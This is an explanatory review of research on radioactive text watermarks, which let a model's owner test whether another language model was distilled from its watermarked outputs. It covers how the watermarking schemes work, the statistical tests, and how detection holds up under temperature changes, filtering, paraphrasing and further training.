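# Radioactive Watermarks: Detecting That a Language Model Was Trained on Another Model's Outputs

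## What is a radioactive watermark, and how is a model tested for it?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. A watermark is a statistical pattern in these picks that readers cannot see but anyone with a secret key can check for. The watermark is radioactive if a second model trained on the marked text picks up a trace of the pattern that the key holder can detect.

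Interest in such traces comes from distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities. Distillation costs much less than paying people to write training examples. It can also happen by accident, as when crowd workers hired to write examples use a chatbot instead. The teacher's owner usually doesn't see the training and has only a suspect model that may or may not be a student. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a statistical test for this situation in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, and later work from the same group at Meta still uses it.

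### How the mark gets into the text

The green list, the scheme that most of this research uses, comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the teacher writes each token, the scheme runs through four steps:

1. It takes the last k tokens, the watermark window, and feeds them with the secret key into a hash function. The output looks random but is always the same for the same key and window.
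2. That output seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list with a share γ of the tokens and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.
4. It converts the adjusted logits into probabilities as usual and samples the next token.

The original version used a window of one token. Sander and colleagues mostly used two, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 3.

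Adding δ multiplies the odds of any green token against any red one by e^δ, which is about 20 when δ is 3. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the model now picks the green one over the red one about 95% of the time. The effect is much smaller where the model is nearly certain. A red token with a probability of 99.9% still keeps about 98% even if all the alternatives are green. Predictable text therefore carries little of the watermark, since the model almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack" even when "Obama" is red.

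Checking a text for the watermark requires the key but not the model. The detector rebuilds the green list for each window and counts how many tokens are green. In unmarked text each token should be green with probability γ, so over N tokens the count follows a binomial distribution with mean γN and standard deviation √(Nγ(1 − γ)). The p-value is the probability of getting a count at least as high as the one observed by chance. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a marked passage of 36 tokens had 28 green ones, compared with 9 expected by chance, for a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The binomial distribution assumes that the keyed hash behaves like true randomness, an idealisation that *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) states explicitly. This assumption hardly matters for a few dozen tokens, but it does matter for hundreds of thousands.

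The green list changes the teacher's probabilities. The Gumbel-max rule, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed in 2023, leaves them alone, at least on average. Here the key and the window give every candidate token v a pseudo-random number R_v between 0 and 1, and the teacher writes the token with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.5 has its number squared. A token with probability 0.01 has its number raised to the hundredth power, which turns 0.9 into 0.00003, so an unlikely token needs a number extremely close to 1 to win. Over random draws of the numbers, token v wins with probability exactly p_v. (To see why, treat −ln(R_v)/p_v as the waiting time of an alarm that rings at rate p_v. The winning token is the first alarm to ring, and the rates add up to one.)

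The Gumbel-max detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the tokens of a text. In unmarked text, this value averages 1 per token and the total follows a gamma distribution, which is used to compute the p-value. Marked text scores higher because the watermark tends to select tokens with high R.

A watermark with this property is called distortion-free, meaning that each token keeps the probability the model gave it, averaged over keys. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextSeal* that this guarantee covers single tokens, not whole answers. With one fixed key, plain Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If a window recurs within the answer, the watermark uses the same numbers again, and the text can fall into a loop. Extending the guarantee to a whole answer requires an extra rule, such as switching the watermark off for windows that have already occurred.

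SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models, is related to both schemes. According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025), the sampler draws a large pool of candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and runs them through a knockout tournament, in which scores derived from the key and the window decide the winners. SynthID-Text has a distorting mode, which lowers text quality slightly to make the mark stronger, and a non-distorting mode. Nature Asia reports that a trial on about 20 million Gemini responses suggested the non-distorting mode did not lower quality. This scheme also fails on predictable text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that its test of the non-distorting mode detected marked code barely better than chance, and that between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical,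 character for character, with and without the watermark.

### From marked images to marked text

The word "radioactive" comes from *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether an image classifier had been trained on a particular dataset. The name refers to medical tracers. For each class of image, the researchers picked a random direction in a neural network's feature space, then changed the pixels imperceptibly to shift the images' features slightly in that direction. A classifier trained on these images learns weights for each class that lean toward that class's direction. If a classifier was not trained on them, the direction is random relative to its weights, so the distribution of the angle between them is known exactly and can be used to compute a p-value. With 1% of the training images marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴.

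Radioactive images needed a special mark because a network learning to sort images ignores any pattern that does not help it sort them, so an ordinary watermark leaves no usable trace. A language model learns to predict the next token, and a text watermark is in the choice of the next token, so the model learns the watermark as it learns the text. This is probably why text watermarks turn out to be radioactive even when nobody designed them to be.

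Student models can learn a watermark when that is the aim. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes students that were trained to imitate a watermarked teacher and then wrote detectably watermarked text without any watermarking code. Sander and colleagues looked for a fainter signal, in a student whose developer does not want the watermark and whose training data contains only a small share of watermarked text.

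They gave two definitions. Both use a statistical test T and a null hypothesis, the "nothing happened" case that T tries to reject.

- Text radioactivity: a dataset is α-radioactive for T if the null hypothesis covers every suspect that did not train on that dataset, and T can reject it with a p-value below α.
- Model radioactivity: a teacher is α-radioactive for T if the null hypothesis covers every suspect that did not train on the teacher's outputs, and T can reject it with a p-value below α.

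Radioactivity is therefore a property of a text or a teacher relative to a particular test, and a better test can make the same text more radioactive. An owner who does not know which outputs the suspect's developer collected needs the second definition. It also lets the owner test on several kinds of text, such as different languages, and combine the p-values into one.

### What the tester has to work with

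How the test runs depends partly on the tester's access to the suspect model. A tester with open-weight access can run the model and read its predicted probabilities for any text, while one with text-only access can only send prompts and read the answers, as with most commercial chatbots.

Tests also differ in what the tester knows about the training data. In supervised testing, the tester has the teacher outputs that the suspect model may have been trained on, for instance because the suspect model's developer used an identifiable account and the teacher's owner kept the logs. In unsupervised testing, the tester has no such record. Sander and colleagues consider the unsupervised case the most realistic, which seems right, since a developer who wants to hide the use of the teacher's outputs can spread the queries over other people's accounts.

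| Setting | Text the tester uses | What the tester scores | Does membership inference work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, supervised | Logged teacher outputs | The suspect's next-token predictions | Yes |
| Open-weight, unsupervised | New marked text from the teacher | The suspect's next-token predictions | No |
| Text-only, supervised | Prompts from the logs | Answers, at windows found in the logs | No |
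| Text-only, unsupervised | New prompts | Answers, at windows found in new marked text | No |

Membership inference, in the last column, is an older way to find out what a model trained on, and it needs no watermark. It tests whether given texts were in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns them unusually high probabilities. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so it doesn't work with text-only access. It also requires the texts themselves, so the teacher's owner would have to store everything the teacher generated.

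Sablayrolles and colleagues also objected that these methods provide no level of significance. Sander and colleagues addressed this by testing a whole collection of outputs at once. They compared how well the suspect model predicted the logged outputs with how well it predicted new text from the same teacher, and computed a p-value for the difference. With open weights and complete logs, this gave p-values around 10⁻³⁰, so the owner doesn't need a watermark in that setting. The method requires logs, and it stopped working when the suspect model had been trained on less than about 2% of the logged text.

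### How the 2024 test works

The obvious test, running the ordinary watermark detector on text the suspect model writes, is weak because the green lists of different windows are unrelated. Learning which tokens tend to follow one window teaches the model nothing about any other, so the trace exists only at windows that occurred in the marked training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible two-token windows, and a training set of 14 million tokens, the size Sander and colleagues used, contains at most 14 million of them. Real text reuses common windows heavily, so the overlap is much larger than that ratio suggests. Still, much of what the suspect model writes follows windows that were not in the marked training text, and those tokens only add noise.

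The 2024 test therefore examines the suspect model's predictions in contexts where the teacher's watermark could have left a trace. If the suspect's weights are open, the tester feeds it watermarked text from the teacher. At each position, the suspect predicts the next token from the teacher's text so far. The tester then computes the green list from the last k tokens of that text and checks whether the suspect's top prediction is on it. The teacher's own next token doesn't count towards the score, since it would often be green anyway in watermarked text. Sander and colleagues call this method reading mode, and it doesn't require the suspect to generate any text.

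With text-only access, the tester prompts the suspect model, collects its answers, and scores a token only if the window before it also occurs in the teacher's watermarked text, either the logged outputs or a new batch. Sander and colleagues collected about 1.5 million tokens of answers with on the order of 10,000 queries, and 600,000 of those tokens could be scored. The open-weight test used only 225,000 tokens and still gave much lower p-values. In the unsupervised setting, the open-weight test reached a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked.

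Scoring that many tokens exposes the test to two kinds of false alarm, and de-duplication has a rule for each.

The first rule is to score each combination of window and token only once. The hash always colours the same combination the same way, so repeats add no new evidence. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an unwatermarked text about Barack Obama will look watermarked if every repeat of the name is counted. Ordinary watermark detectors already needed this rule.

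The second is specific to testing models. The tester's inputs are full of marked text, and a model can copy from its input. Sander and colleagues give the example of a passage that contains "The weather is nice" twice, where "nice" is green after "weather is". Almost any competent model will predict "nice" after the second "weather is" by copying the first occurrence, so the green prediction has nothing to do with training. In the text-only setting, a prompt that asks the suspect to repeat a marked sentence has the same effect more directly. The tester therefore skips any window that has already appeared in the input available to the suspect.

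Sander and colleagues checked the rules by running the test on a model that had never seen marked text. A sound test gives clean models p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. With only the first rule in place, the p-values averaged below 10⁻³⁰ for text-only access, which would be overwhelming but false evidence that the model had trained on marked text, and 0.053 for open weights. With both rules, the averages were 0.42 for text-only access and 0.46 for open weights. Both are compatible with 0.5, since a sound test's average over ten runs would vary by about 0.09 either way, but Sander and colleagues suspect a small remaining bias from word sequences shorter than the window.

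This is good evidence that the second rule fixes a serious fault, but weaker evidence that very small p-values are accurate. The experiments used different texts and keys but only one clean model, to save computation. A handful of runs also cannot show that a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to one false alarm in ten billion, so the test relies on the binomial formula for that.

### An illustrative example

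Suppose γ = 0.25 and the tester scores 225,000 tokens after de-duplication, both as in the open-weight experiments. The expected number of green tokens by chance is 0.25 × 225,000 = 56,250, with a standard deviation of √(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 205. If 25.5% of the suspect's predictions are green (an invented figure), that is 57,375 tokens, which is 1,125 more than expected, or about 5.5 standard deviations. The p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

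Over 1,000 tokens, the same share is 255 green tokens against an expected 250, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count at least that high would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The excess measured in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of tokens. At about 120,000 tokens, an excess of half a percentage point reaches four standard deviations, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for marked text.

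The same arithmetic magnifies small errors in γ. The binomial formula holds on average over all possible keys, but a tester uses one key, which may by chance colour a few very common word sequences green. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) reports an average green share of 25.74% in unmarked text with γ = 0.25 and a one-token window, and a different bias with a different key. That share is higher than the 25.5% in the example, and over 225,000 tokens the binomial formula would put it about eight standard deviations above 25%, even though the text has no watermark. The measurement counted every token, including repeats. De-duplication removes much of the problem by stopping common sequences from being counted repeatedly, but Fernandez and colleagues warn that it may not be enough to make the p-values valid. They therefore try 50 candidate keys on unmarked text and keep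 the one whose p-values are spread most evenly.

If a teacher model has already written millions of answers under one key, its owner can no longer choose the key but can still run the test on models known to be clean and check the results. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) builds the comparison into a different kind of watermark. Its secret key is a random selection of word pairs, and the test compares how often the suspect model uses the selected pairs with how often it uses the rest. The guarantee against false alarms comes from the random selection of the key, so it requires no assumptions about language.

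Depending on how the teacher applies the watermark, the test can also flag a model that never trained on the teacher's outputs. WaterMax, for example, generates several unmarked versions of a passage and keeps the one with the highest watermark score. A model that writes much like the teacher will tend to predict the same high-scoring tokens, even without training on them. When Fernandez and colleagues ran the radioactivity test with about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text on a model that had never trained on it, the p-value was 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.93 for ordinary green-list text.

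## How reliably do the tests detect training on watermarked text?

The tests' reliability depends heavily on the tester's access to the suspect model. A tester who has the model's weights can usually detect training on watermarked text, even when little of the training data was watermarked. If the tester has only the model's text, results range from near-certainty to barely better than chance, depending on the teacher model, the watermark window and how the developer fine-tuned the suspect model.

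### The 2024 experiment

Sander and colleagues used Llama-2-chat-7B as the teacher and an older model, Llama-1-7B, as the student. They showed the teacher a few example tasks with answers, asked it for twenty more, and repeated this until they had 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They used a green-list watermark with k = 2, δ = 3 and γ = 0.25. They made six training sets of equal size, in which 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100% of the pairs were watermarked. The same teacher generated the remaining pairs with the watermark switched off. They then fine-tuned a separate student on each set (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset).

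| Access to the suspect | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | p below 10⁻³⁰ at 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ at 5% marked, below 10⁻¹⁰ at 10% |
| Text-only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ at 1% marked | p about 10⁻⁵ at 10% marked |

Most of these figures are averages of log p over ten batches of text from a single student. They measure how strong the trace was in that student, but not how often the test would detect training in other students trained the same way. Some batches also gave weaker results than the average. In the text-only, unsupervised setting with 10% marked data, the average corresponds to a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the worst of the ten batches gave only 0.004. Sander and colleagues say that 5% is not a universal threshold, since it depends on the watermark and the fine-tuning.

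Partial logs help when enough of them overlap with the training data. With open weights and 5% of the training data watermarked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when 0.1% of the logged text had been used in training, little better than with no logs. It fell to 10⁻¹⁶ at 5% overlap and below 10⁻³⁰ at 10%.

The open-weight test found stronger evidence of training on watermarked text when people, instead of the teacher, wrote the unmarked 90% of the data. The p-value fell from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³². Sander and colleagues suspect that human text shares fewer word sequences with the teacher's text and so overwrites less of the watermark's trace. If so, the main experiment was a hard case for detection, because a developer would rarely mix marked and unmarked text from the same teacher.

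Training on watermarked text was much easier to detect when the watermark window was short. To compare window lengths, Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on marked continuations of Wikipedia articles and scored 30,000 tokens of their answers. With the green list, the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁴ for a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ for two tokens and 0.04 for four. Gumbel-max followed the same pattern, with 10⁻⁴⁷, 10⁻¹⁸ and 0.002. The watermark in the training text itself was about equally easy to detect at every length. The difference arises because short windows recur constantly, so the student is trained on the same favoured token after them many times, and more of the windows in the test text also appeared in its training data.

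Heavier training also leaves a clearer trace. In open-weight, unsupervised tests on 10,000 tokens, with all the training data watermarked, the standard recipe gave a p-value of 10⁻³², and a tenfold higher learning rate gave 10⁻⁵⁸. A single pass over the data gave 10⁻²¹. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small add-on matrices instead, weakened the trace considerably. A version that also compresses the frozen weights gave only 10⁻¹¹. Model size hardly mattered. A 13-billion-parameter student and a 65-billion-parameter teacher both gave results close to the standard ones.

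### Distilled reasoning traces

Developers now often distil reasoning traces, the long step-by-step workings a model writes before its answer. In the 2026 *TextSeal* paper, Sander and colleagues tested whether a watermark survives this kind of distillation. Their teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved maths problems with its output watermarked by Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text or their own scheme, TextSeal, each using a three-token window. TextSeal is a variant of Gumbel-max that picks one of two secret keys at random for each token, so the same prompt can produce different answers. After discarding wrong, unfinished and repetitive traces, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the roughly 2,000 to 2,400 traces left for each watermark.

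All three watermarks left a detectable trace. The strongest published result is p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal, from a version of the test that gives more weight to positions where the next token is hard to predict. Without the weighting, the p-value was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴. A summary table in the same paper lists much weaker results for the main runs, about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text, and the paper does not explain the gap. TextSeal's lead over Gumbel-max came from having more usable training data. When the amounts were equal, Gumbel-max left the stronger trace.

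Even the weakest of these figures would be overwhelming evidence, but this is the easiest setting for the test. The tester had open weights and fed the student the traces it had trained on, after filtering. Membership inference can also work under these conditions. The experiment mainly shows that distortion-free watermarks with a three-token window pass into a student through low-rank fine-tuning on a couple of thousand examples. The watermark didn't make the traces less useful for training. The students' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, much as it did with unmarked traces.

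### Choosing tokens that a student will absorb

An ordinary green list raises every green token by the same amount, including tokens that no student is likely to pick up. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, concentrate the watermark on tokens that a student is likely to learn. The teacher's owner doesn't know which model the student will be, so a small proxy model stands in for it. At each step, the method adds λΔ_t to the teacher's logit for token t, where λ sets the strength and

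Δ_t = q_t × (1[t is green] − L).

Here q_t is the proxy's probability for token t, 1[t is green] equals 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. The owner wants training to raise L in the student because the test detects that increase. Δ_t is the rate at which L changes in the proxy as the logit of t increases. Using Δ_t as a guide to training assumes that all logits respond to training equally and independently, which holds exactly only if training changes only the model's final layer.

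If the proxy gives one green token a probability of 0.4, another green token 0.01, and everything else is red, then L = 0.41. Δ_t is 0.4 × 0.59 = 0.236 for the likely green token and 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.0059 for the unlikely one, a fortieth as much. An ordinary green list would raise both by δ. When the proxy gives a token a probability of 0.999, that token's Δ_t is within about 0.001 of zero whether it is green or red, so very predictable text barely changes.

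To test a suspect, the owner measures g, the average probability that it picks a green token, over n contexts that all end in different windows. The p-value is then

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

This is an upper bound, so it overstates the chance of a false alarm. With γ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and g = 0.51, it gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the binomial formula would give about 10⁻¹⁰ for the same share of green tokens.

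On GSM8K, the new method reached a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list at equal teacher accuracy. A threshold of 0.01 could still flag up to one clean model in a hundred. Xu and colleagues also trained 100 students on text marked with each method and 100 on unmarked text, at settings that left the teacher with 67% accuracy for the new method and 66% for the green list. With text-only access and a student from a different model family than the proxy, the new method detected 55% of the students and the green list 24%. There were no false alarms among the 100 clean students, though that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The test was unsupervised, but it used new teacher answers to the same questions the student had trained on, which makes detection easier than it would be in most real cases. When the tester had the actual training data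 and the proxy differed from the student, the new method lost its advantage over the green list.

Raising λ greatly reduces the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K, from about 80% at λ = 64 to 60% at λ = 172 and 40% at λ = 384. Few companies would accept that for ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues expect owners to switch the method on only for streams of requests that look like distillation. The student's training data would then mix marked and unmarked text. The trace fades as the marked share falls, and both methods gave weak results at low shares.

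### Text-only testing with Watermark Basins

The 2024 text-only test examines individual tokens and works only if the suspect model repeats token windows from the teacher's watermarked text. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) replaces the token count with a comparison of what different texts would teach a model.

Chang and colleagues first trained two copies of one open-weight model, one on watermarked traces and one on unmarked traces, and compared how the weights had changed. Much of the change was common to both copies and reflected learning the maths. The rest was in a direction specific to the watermark key. Moving the marked student's weights a short way along that direction removed the watermark signal, while much larger moves along the maths direction left it detectable. They call the region of weights where the signal persists a basin.

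A tester with text-only access can't see the weights, so the detector looks for the same direction in the suspect's answers. It works in three stages:

1. The tester runs the suspect's answers through a small clean model, the probe, and computes the gradient for each answer, which is the change in the probe's trainable weights that would make that answer more likely. The average over about 1,900 answers is a single vector, a list of numbers that describes what the suspect's text would teach. The tester computes the same kind of vector for text that the teacher writes under the true key, and under each of 999 decoy keys that have never been in use.
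2. These vectors all look alike at first, because they all come from maths answers in a similar format. The tester therefore computes gradients for text from 43 clean models, finds the 100 main directions in which they vary, and removes those directions from every vector.
3. The tester measures how closely the remaining suspect vector lines up with the vector for each of the 1,000 keys. The p-value is the true key's rank divided by 1,000, so it is 0.001 if the true key comes first.

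If the suspect never learned from text marked with the true key, that key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. This argument doesn't require a formula for how green tokens are distributed in clean text. With 1,000 keys, however, the p-value can't go below 0.001. Reaching one in a million would take about a million keys, and each key takes around 27 minutes on one GPU, for a total of about 450,000 GPU-hours. The 1,000-key version takes about 450 GPU-hours to set up and 1.6 for each suspect.

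The guarantee also holds only on average across keys, and an owner has just one. At a nominal 5% threshold, the test flagged 4.3% of the clean cases with the median key, but between 23% and 26% with the worst key, depending on the window. With 1,000 keys, chance alone would produce a worst case of up to about 13.5%. An owner should therefore try the key on clean models first, as with the older test.

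For the main comparison, Chang and colleagues distilled a TextSeal-watermarked teacher into 24 models, from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. They trained 50 students from each model, or 1,200 for every window length, entirely on watermarked maths traces. The table gives the share of students that each test detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark window | Watermark Basins | 2024 text-only test |
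|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

The conditions favoured detection because the test questions came from the same maths collection as the training questions and used the same system prompt. The new detector mostly missed students that had learned little maths, but it also caught only 24% of the Qwen3-8B-Base students distilled with the three-token window, which solved 87% of GSM8K. Chang and colleagues' conclusion that a developer can escape the detector only by giving up the ability they wanted to copy is therefore too strong. On Gemma-2-2B, a weak model, the older test caught 88% of students with a one-token window, while the new detector caught 7%.

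Detection also worked with other watermarks, though less consistently. With a three-token window and again at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector caught all the students trained on Gumbel-max text, 78% of those trained on SynthID-Text output and 34% of those trained on green-list text. When the teacher was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the detector caught 30% of the students.

The test is weakest when only some of the training data is watermarked. With a three-token window and a 1% false-positive rate, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were watermarked, and its detection rate passed 90% only when 75% were. The rank of the low-rank fine-tuning, which sets the size of the add-on matrices, mattered about as much. The detection rate was 16% at rank 16 and 100% at rank 512, the rank used in the main comparison.

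The 2024 text-only test, by contrast, found some evidence of training on marked text when 10% of the data was marked. But that 10% was 10,000 instruction pairs, while 10% of Chang and colleagues' data was 190 traces. They kept the total at 1,900 traces throughout, so it's unclear whether the limit depends on the share of marked text or on the amount.

### Why the 2024 test does so much worse here

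With a two-token window and fully watermarked data, the 2024 text-only test reached a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ from 30,000 tokens. In the new comparison, with the same window and about a million tokens, it detected 12% of the student models at a threshold of 0.001. Careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain the difference, since two of the test's inventors, Tom Sander and Pierre Fernandez, also worked on the new paper. But the two experiments differ in several ways at once.

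| | Sander and colleagues, main 2024 experiment | Chang and colleagues, main comparison | Did the newer work test this factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Green list, δ = 3, γ = 0.25 | TextSeal | Yes, but with a weaker green list |
| Window | 2 tokens | 1, 2 or 3 tokens | Yes |
| Training data | 14 million tokens of general instructions | 1,900 maths traces | Other teachers, but not other amounts |
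| Fine-tuning | All weights | Low-rank, rank 512 | Other ranks, but not all weights |

The window explains the fall from 29% to 1.3%, but not the poor result at two tokens, the length in the original experiment.

The type of watermark is probably not the main cause. When Chang and colleagues tried a green list, the older test detected only 8% of the students with a one-token window and 4% with a two-token window. Their green list was weaker (δ = 2 and γ = 0.5), so the original settings might have done better. However, the 2024 paper found a stronger trace from Gumbel-max, which TextSeal builds on, than from its own green list.

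Predictable text accounts for part of the gap. When Chang and colleagues gave more weight to tokens where the teacher had been uncertain, the older test's detection rate under TextSeal rose from 28% to 60% with a one-token window and from 6% to 40% with a two-token window, but stayed at 2% with a three-token window. Maths reasoning may offer fewer token choices for a watermark to influence than general instructions do, although nobody has compared the two directly.

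The choice of teacher made a large difference. With a three-token window, the older test detected 64% of Llama-3.1-8B's students, 42% of QwQ-32B's and 2% of gpt-oss-120B's. (It detected 1% of the original teacher's students, but that figure is not quite comparable because they trained for three passes over the data instead of eight.) Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between teachers to repetition. The Llama students repeated 92% of their two-word contexts, and the gpt-oss students repeated 65%. This explanation fits how the test works, but three teachers are too few to prove it.

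The older test did best at around half a million tokens and got worse with more text, because de-duplication limited how much new evidence the extra text could add, while tokens without a trace of the watermark kept accumulating. The main comparison used about twice as many tokens, which probably reduced the test's power somewhat.

The effect of the amount of training data can only be inferred. The *TextSeal* paper reports 3,300 to 3,500 tokens per trace for most of its runs with the same teacher on similar problems, so 1,900 traces would come to about 6 million tokens, less than half of the 14 million used in 2024. But the 2024 test worked with only 10% marked data, or about 1.4 million marked tokens, so a shortage of marked text can't be the whole explanation. The Llama teacher also wrote by far the shortest traces of the three replacement teachers, yet its students were the easiest to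 detect.

Low-rank fine-tuning is a more plausible explanation. It had already weakened the open-weight results in 2024, and in the newer experiments the older test did best at the highest rank, 1,024. Chang and colleagues did not run the older test on fully fine-tuned students, so the size of this effect is unknown.

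## Does the trace survive filtering, paraphrasing and further training?

Developers usually choose how randomly the teacher samples, discard bad answers before training the student, and may reword the rest. They often compress or retrain the student afterwards. Discarding bad answers hardly affects the trace. Rewording and further training can hide it from a tester who can see only the student's text, and the students' GSM8K scores still rose in the published experiments.

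### Sampling temperature

A model divides its logits by a number called the temperature before it samples a token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At 0.5, the probabilities of two tokens change from 80% and 20% to 94% and 6%.

This weakens the watermark at the source, since predictable text carries little of it. In the *TextSeal* paper, Sander and colleagues give a lower bound for text marked with Gumbel-max. Its average score per token is at least

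1 + (π²/6 − 1)H,

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p ln p, which measures how uncertain the model is. Unmarked text averages 1. In the 80/20 case H is 0.50, so the watermark adds at least 0.32 to the average. At a temperature of 0.5, H falls to 0.22 and the guaranteed addition to 0.14.

The student then has a weaker pattern to learn. Chang and colleagues distilled up to 100 students at each of three temperatures and ran both text-only tests on them. The table shows the share of students detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

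| Temperature | Watermark Basins, 1-token window | Watermark Basins, 3-token window | 2024 text-only test, 1-token window | 2024 text-only test, 3-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 99% | 43% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 93% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 51% | 7% | 2% |

At lower temperatures, the 2024 test lost most of its power. Watermark Basins held up better, probably because it adds up small effects across the whole text rather than relying on exact windows recurring. Chang and colleagues conclude that lowering the temperature is an easy way to evade the older test but not theirs. That holds for one-token windows but overstates how well their test works for three-token windows, where detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 88% to 22%. Their detector always used reference texts sampled at a temperature of 1, so a tester who knew the developer's setting might do better.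 They don't report how lower temperatures affected the students' accuracy.

### Filtering

Developers who distil reasoning traces usually keep only the good ones. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues kept a trace only if it was complete, reached the right answer and repeated no 100-character passage three or more times. Of the 5,000 traces generated with each watermark, 47.0% passed this filter for TextSeal, 48.2% for SynthID-Text and 39.8% for Gumbel-max, compared with 48.0% of unmarked traces. All three watermarks still carried over to the student models, which improved at maths about as much as students trained on unmarked traces.

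The watermark survives this kind of filter because the key mostly affects choices between acceptable tokens, which rarely change whether an answer is correct. Filtering can still weaken the trace indirectly by reducing the amount of watermarked text left to train on. Gumbel-max had the lowest pass rate, perhaps because it tends to produce loops, which the rule against repetition filters out.

The tester in that experiment used only the traces that passed the filter. A real owner with complete logs would have all 5,000 traces and wouldn't know which ones the developer kept. This difference should matter little with open weights, since the 2024 test worked well even when the student had trained on only a tenth of the logged text.

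These results come from filtering for correctness, so they don't show how well a filter designed to detect the watermark would work. Chang and colleagues argue that a developer without the key cannot tell marked text from unmarked text. If so, such a filter would have no basis for selecting text. The argument fits distortion-free watermarks best, because a green list changes the teacher's probabilities.

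### Paraphrasing

Rewording breaks the link between a token and its window. Suppose the teacher writes "the results are clear and" with a three-token window, and someone changes "results" to "findings". The new word is green only by chance. The next three words are also green only by chance, because "results" was in their windows and the new windows produce unrelated green lists. One substitution therefore removes the watermark at four positions, or at two with a one-token window.

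If a paraphrase replaced 30% of the tokens at random (an illustrative figure), a combination of window and token would survive with probability 0.7² = 49% for a one-token window and 0.7⁴ = 24% for a three-token window. A student trained only on the paraphrase can learn only from the combinations that survive.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a developer can remove an inherited watermark from a student model and keep the abilities the model learned.

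Chang and colleagues measured how the trace fades as the rewording gets heavier. They had a model rewrite the reasoning in every trace at one of three strengths, left the final answers alone, and trained 20 students on each version. These are the detection rates for a three-token window at a 5% false-positive rate:

| Rewriting | Watermark Basins | 2024 text-only test | Open-weight test, original traces | Open-weight test, rewritten traces |
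|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 90% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 5% | 5% | 55% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 0% | 0% | 10% | 55% |

At this threshold, a test flags about 5% of clean models, so both text-only tests were useless after moderate rewriting. A one-token window helped a little. With it, Watermark Basins detected 33% of students after moderate rewriting and 13% after aggressive rewriting.

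Students trained on the rewritten traces solved more than 77% of GSM8K problems on average, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the original traces. Chang and colleagues don't explain the gain, which may come from the rewriting model's own skill at maths.

The last column requires the rewritten traces, which only the developer has. Chang and colleagues conclude from it that moderate rewriting hides the watermark from the tester but leaves it in the student's weights. The results may show only that the rewritten traces still carried part of the watermark and that the student had memorised those traces.

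### Watermarks in behaviour

*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the teacher's behaviour rather than its choice of tokens, because a behaviour such as asking a follow-up question remains the same when the wording changes. A hidden instruction gives the teacher a recognisable habit, and students trained on its answers pick it up. The tester needs access only to the student's text output.

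The experiments tested three habits in the teacher model. With the constant question, every answer ended with a question about the user's purpose or technical set-up. With the occasional question, answers to about 20% of prompts ended this way. With the advice habit, answers to those same prompts included conditional advice, such as a sentence beginning "If you're aiming for".

The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 63 students came from training small Gemma, OLMo and Qwen base models, each under seven conditions with three random seeds. Another language model judged the students' answers to 561 new prompts. On follow-up questions, its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators.

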